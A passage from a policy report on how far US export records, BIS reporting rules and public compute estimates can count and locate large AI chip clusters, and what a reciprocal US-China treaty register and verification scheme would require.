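Export records are most useful in Malaysia, but only for recent purchases. Since November 2026, a seller supplying the Johor neocloud has had to apply for a licence and name the site, the quantity and the parent company. If the neocloud bought its chips before then, BIS would have to collect the files from each seller. Import figures are a poor substitute because some of the chips that enter Malaysia leave again inside servers built there. TrendForce (2025) reported that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn assembles racks there too. A French or British official would have only the public estimates and whatever Malaysia chose to share.

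The Chinese site probably falls just short of the test. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds Huawei Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. If this estimate is as reliable as Epoch AI's estimates of IT power usually are, the true figure today could be as high as 113,000. Huawei supplied the chips and owns them, so American sellers have no record of the site, and without secret intelligence a US official knows no more about it than a French or British one. But the site is easier to see from above because its chips are inefficient. It uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Abilene.

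Public estimates also give the best available answer to the original question. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI and CoreWeave each own well over 100,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent large clusters. Some Chinese companies may also have enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined capacity of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and running models. These estimates don't show whether a company has 100,000 chips in one cluster and free on a particular day, but they do produce a list of about ten companies, nearly all American. Export records contribute very little to that list.

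### Most of the chips never leave the United States

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States, compared with about 10% in China. If that share applies to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, about 14.5 million were in the United States, enough for 145 clusters of the size in question. Epoch AI's earlier count, *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, used a different method and put about three-quarters of the performance of known GPU clusters in the United States in May 2025, and 15% in China.

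Export law applies to chips that leave the country, so export records miss most of the places where a frontier training run could happen. This is the largest gap in the records, and the US government once planned to fill it.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. The order didn't specify the numerical precision, so that threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,500 at 8 bits. Abilene would have been far above it. The owner had to report the cluster's location and computing power, but not who was using it.

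In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. American companies that passed the threshold, or planned to within six months, would have reported every quarter. BIS raised the networking speed in the definition to 300 gigabits a second and expected at most about 15 companies to qualify. A register of so few companies would have cost little to run, yet covered a large share of the world's biggest clusters.

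President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule. The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. A later president could restore the duty with another order, as long as Congress keeps renewing that power.

The AI Diffusion Rule might have produced a domestic count indirectly, because it limited where vetted cloud companies could put chips based on their total holdings. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that each company had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and its close allies, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 140,000 in Malaysia. To prove it complied, it would have had to count its American chips too. BIS stopped enforcing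 the rule before any such count was due.

No federal, state, EU or British rule now appears to require owners to report how many AI chips they hold. Existing laws cover neighbouring subjects:

- California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An earlier Californian bill would have made operators of clusters above 10^20 operations a second check their customers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.
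- Texas collects information about new electricity customers of 75 megawatts or more, which would include a site like Abilene but wouldn't identify its chips.
- The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 training operations, and to document the computing power used to train it.
- Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, covers data centres of a megawatt or more, but its subject is protection against attacks and failures.

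An official could combine electricity records, which would show where a large site is, with the AI Act's documents, which would show how much computing a finished model took. But no law requires anyone to report a cluster before it is used for training.

### Who gets to see the records

The Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from publishing licence applications and related information unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. Another law similarly protects export declarations. Companies have good reasons to want this confidentiality, since an application can reveal their customers, prices and expansion plans. But researchers therefore can't check the government's count, and other governments can't rely on seeing it.

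Even parts of the US government rely on outside data. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared AI clusters in different countries, they used Epoch AI's figures and called the Chinese numbers lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. BIS may well have better information on some sites, but it hasn't turned any of it into statistics that others can cite.

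Allied governments see only what the US government decides to share. Britain probably sees more than France because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, but that sharing also depends on American choices. The imbalance could become awkward even when the chips are in an ally's own country. If Nvidia monitored the French company's chips and passed its warnings to BIS, American officials could learn that some had disappeared before the French government did. The French government might then demand the same information, or prefer that French data centres buy chips without the monitoring software.

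Sharing would help the United States too. French officials can find out who rents a French data centre more easily than BIS can, and they have the legal power to enter it. Each government could count the large clusters on its own territory, using the same definitions, and exchange the totals and locations. Scher and colleagues include sharing the locations of large data centres among the steps governments could take now, without a treaty.

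### Records that depend on trade policy

BIS's records about a chip depend on whether it needs a licence, and that can change with trade relations. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it said it would grant one. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in return for a share of the revenue. Each decision changed how many chips might go to China and what paperwork they required.

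The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. If those chips were exported under licence, BIS would have a file on each order, but if a future trade deal removed the licence requirement, they could leave with little more than an ordinary customs declaration. A treaty therefore can't depend on these records, because one party could stop collecting them as a concession in an unrelated negotiation.

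Commercial aims also affect which questions officials ask. According to the think tank IFP, the agencies reviewing H200 licences must assess whether Chinese orders would take supplies from American customers, and refuse the export if so. This requirement gives them a reason to study Nvidia's order book, which contains useful information about the total supply of chips, but not to find out what any buyer, American or Chinese, intends to train.

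These records don't cover chips made in China, whatever the trade policy, and Huawei already ships enough chips in one quarter for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A shortage of memory will probably limit its output for several years. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia's chips about 100 times the total computing power of Huawei's, in line with the forecast that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. American records could therefore cover most of the world's new AI chips for the rest of this decade if they included domestic sales, but they would still miss enough Chinese chips for several frontier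 training runs.

The size of this gap depends on the unit. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. A treaty that limited electricity would therefore constrain China more tightly than one that limited operations per second. The two governments would have to agree on a unit before they compared records.

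### What would carry over to AI governance

The records have large gaps, but the capacity to produce them is also useful. BIS has staff who can read a chip's specifications, trace a holding company and recognise a false end-use statement. Sellers have compliance departments that collect the information. The rules define an AI chip, total processing performance and an ultimate parent, and thousands of companies have had to apply these definitions to real orders. Nvidia's monitoring software and the timed exchange would be as useful to a safety regulator as to an export officer. If Congress created a domestic chip registry, the department could copy much of the form from its monthly reports.

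BIS also has experience verifying compliance with a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for binding private companies to an international agreement, in this case through a 1998 US law and Commerce Department regulations. BIS administers those regulations, collecting declarations from American chemical plants, forwarding them to the international body in The Hague, and accompanying foreign inspectors on site. This work is much closer to what an AI agreement would need than anything BIS does about chips, because it gives other governments information about American companies.

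Export controls may also make a treaty easier to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips in a few countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part. If 72% of the computing power is in the United States and 10% in China, an agreement between those two governments could cover about four-fifths of it. The rest would be about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so other governments would still have to join or accept inspections.

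Scher and Thiergart also consider a scenario that would not require a treaty, at least in the short term. If strong export controls and very good cybersecurity preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic law without worrying about secret projects elsewhere. In that case, nearly everything worth monitoring would be in the United States, where BIS currently has the fewest records. More effective export controls would therefore make a domestic register more important.

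Some of the capacity won't transfer easily. Export officers look for goods going to the wrong customer, and a company like Microsoft is a trustworthy customer by that standard. But a safety regulator might be most interested in Microsoft, because it has so many chips. BIS would need many more staff, and they would need different priorities. It would also have to learn to question some of the American companies whose cooperation it now relies on to find smugglers.

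### How China has responded

If one country tracks chips in a rival country, a later agreement between them could be harder to reach. The clearest evidence is from 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The agency referred to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors, and the press soon reported that officials were pressing Chinese companies to avoid the H20.

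The Chinese agency itself cited the American proposals, which is good evidence that compulsory tracking causes distrust. The distrust is understandable because a Chinese official can't tell from outside whether a chip that reports its location to an American company could report anything else, and some members of Congress had asked for ways to disable smuggled chips. The agency may have had other motives, such as gaining leverage in trade talks or helping Huawei.

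The evidence that tracking speeds up substitution is weaker. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the second quarter of its fiscal 2026, but that quarter ended on 27 July, before the summons, and the American licence requirement had already stopped the sales. Epoch AI says Huawei became China's main source of AI computing power because Nvidia's exports paused after the United States tightened the rules on the H20. It adds that the comparison uses rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform.

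The H200 is a better test because the US government had agreed to the sales. IFP reports that in March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the company had secured Chinese regulatory approvals and would restart production for customers there. Yet by May, none of the chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia described itself in its annual filing as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market. It also cites a Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI GPUs could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. The analysts attributed the projected fall to American restrictions and to pressure on Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80% of domestic demand.

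China would probably be building its own chips with or without location checks, since it has already lost access to a supplier once and will plan for losing it again. Tracking gives Chinese officials another argument for buying from Huawei, one that is easy to explain to the public, but the memory shortage limits how quickly they can act on it. The greater harm may come later, if American and Chinese negotiators want to use location checks in a treaty after Chinese officials have spent years describing them as spyware.

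Some designs would be easier to accept than others. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip can prove roughly where it is without revealing its exact location. If China ran some of the servers that sent the timed messages, and American chips also answered them, the exchange would look less like surveillance. The Chip Security Act would not set up such an exchange, because it excludes chips in the United States and puts the American government in charge of the results.

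### What a reciprocal agreement would add

An agreement would have to give China information about American chips, as well as giving the United States information about Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. American export records help with only half of this problem, because they contain evidence about what Chinese companies bought but almost none about chips in the United States.

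The draft treaty would first require each government to submit, within 120 days, a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Each government would update it at least every 90 days. Governments would also give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction.

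BIS's monthly reports cover only a few of these items, and only for new sales to five countries. A government with only those reports would have to build most of the register from scratch.

The draft treaty would also reduce the number of places to inspect. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, once inspectors had installed seals and monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of secure facilities. The owners would keep their chips and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do, and governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity. Inspectors would need to be able to reach a site within about 12 hours from an international airport. An export agency can refuse to let a chip go to a building, but it has no power to order measures like these, such as making an American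 university move a cluster it already owns.

Sales records would then become a way to check the declarations. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of records from chip makers, server makers and distributors, and compare the buyers with the owners on each register. They think that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors wouldn't need to copy every invoice, because they could check a limited sample. China would have to open Huawei's books in the same way that the United States opened Nvidia's. This seems the most valuable use of export files in a treaty. The files were written before anyone knew that they would serve as evidence about an AI agreement, so a government would have had less reason to falsify them for that purpose. (Smugglers, of course, had other reasons.)

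The records' secrecy need not stop governments from sharing them with each other. The START I treaty of 1991 included a classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. Two governments could exchange data-centre registers on similar confidential terms. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to this in stages, beginning with limited declarations and moving on to yearly confidential disclosures of data-centre locations and capacities.

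Smuggled chips would be harder to deal with. To declare them honestly, Chinese companies would have to hand over the serial numbers that American prosecutors need to trace the sellers. Some companies would hide the chips instead, and those chips would be the most useful ones for a secret cluster. The agreement would probably need an amnesty, or at least a promise not to use the declarations in export cases. BIS and the Justice Department might resist that, since they collected their evidence to bring such cases.

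Taiwan would also have to take part somehow, because TSMC has the best record of how many chips were made. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan accepts them under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Sellers have to keep export records for only five years, so records of chips sold in 2023 may start to disappear in 2028. If governments concluded a treaty in 2030, there might be no independent way to check many of the older chips they declared. BIS could now require sellers to keep AI-chip records for longer, without waiting for a treaty.
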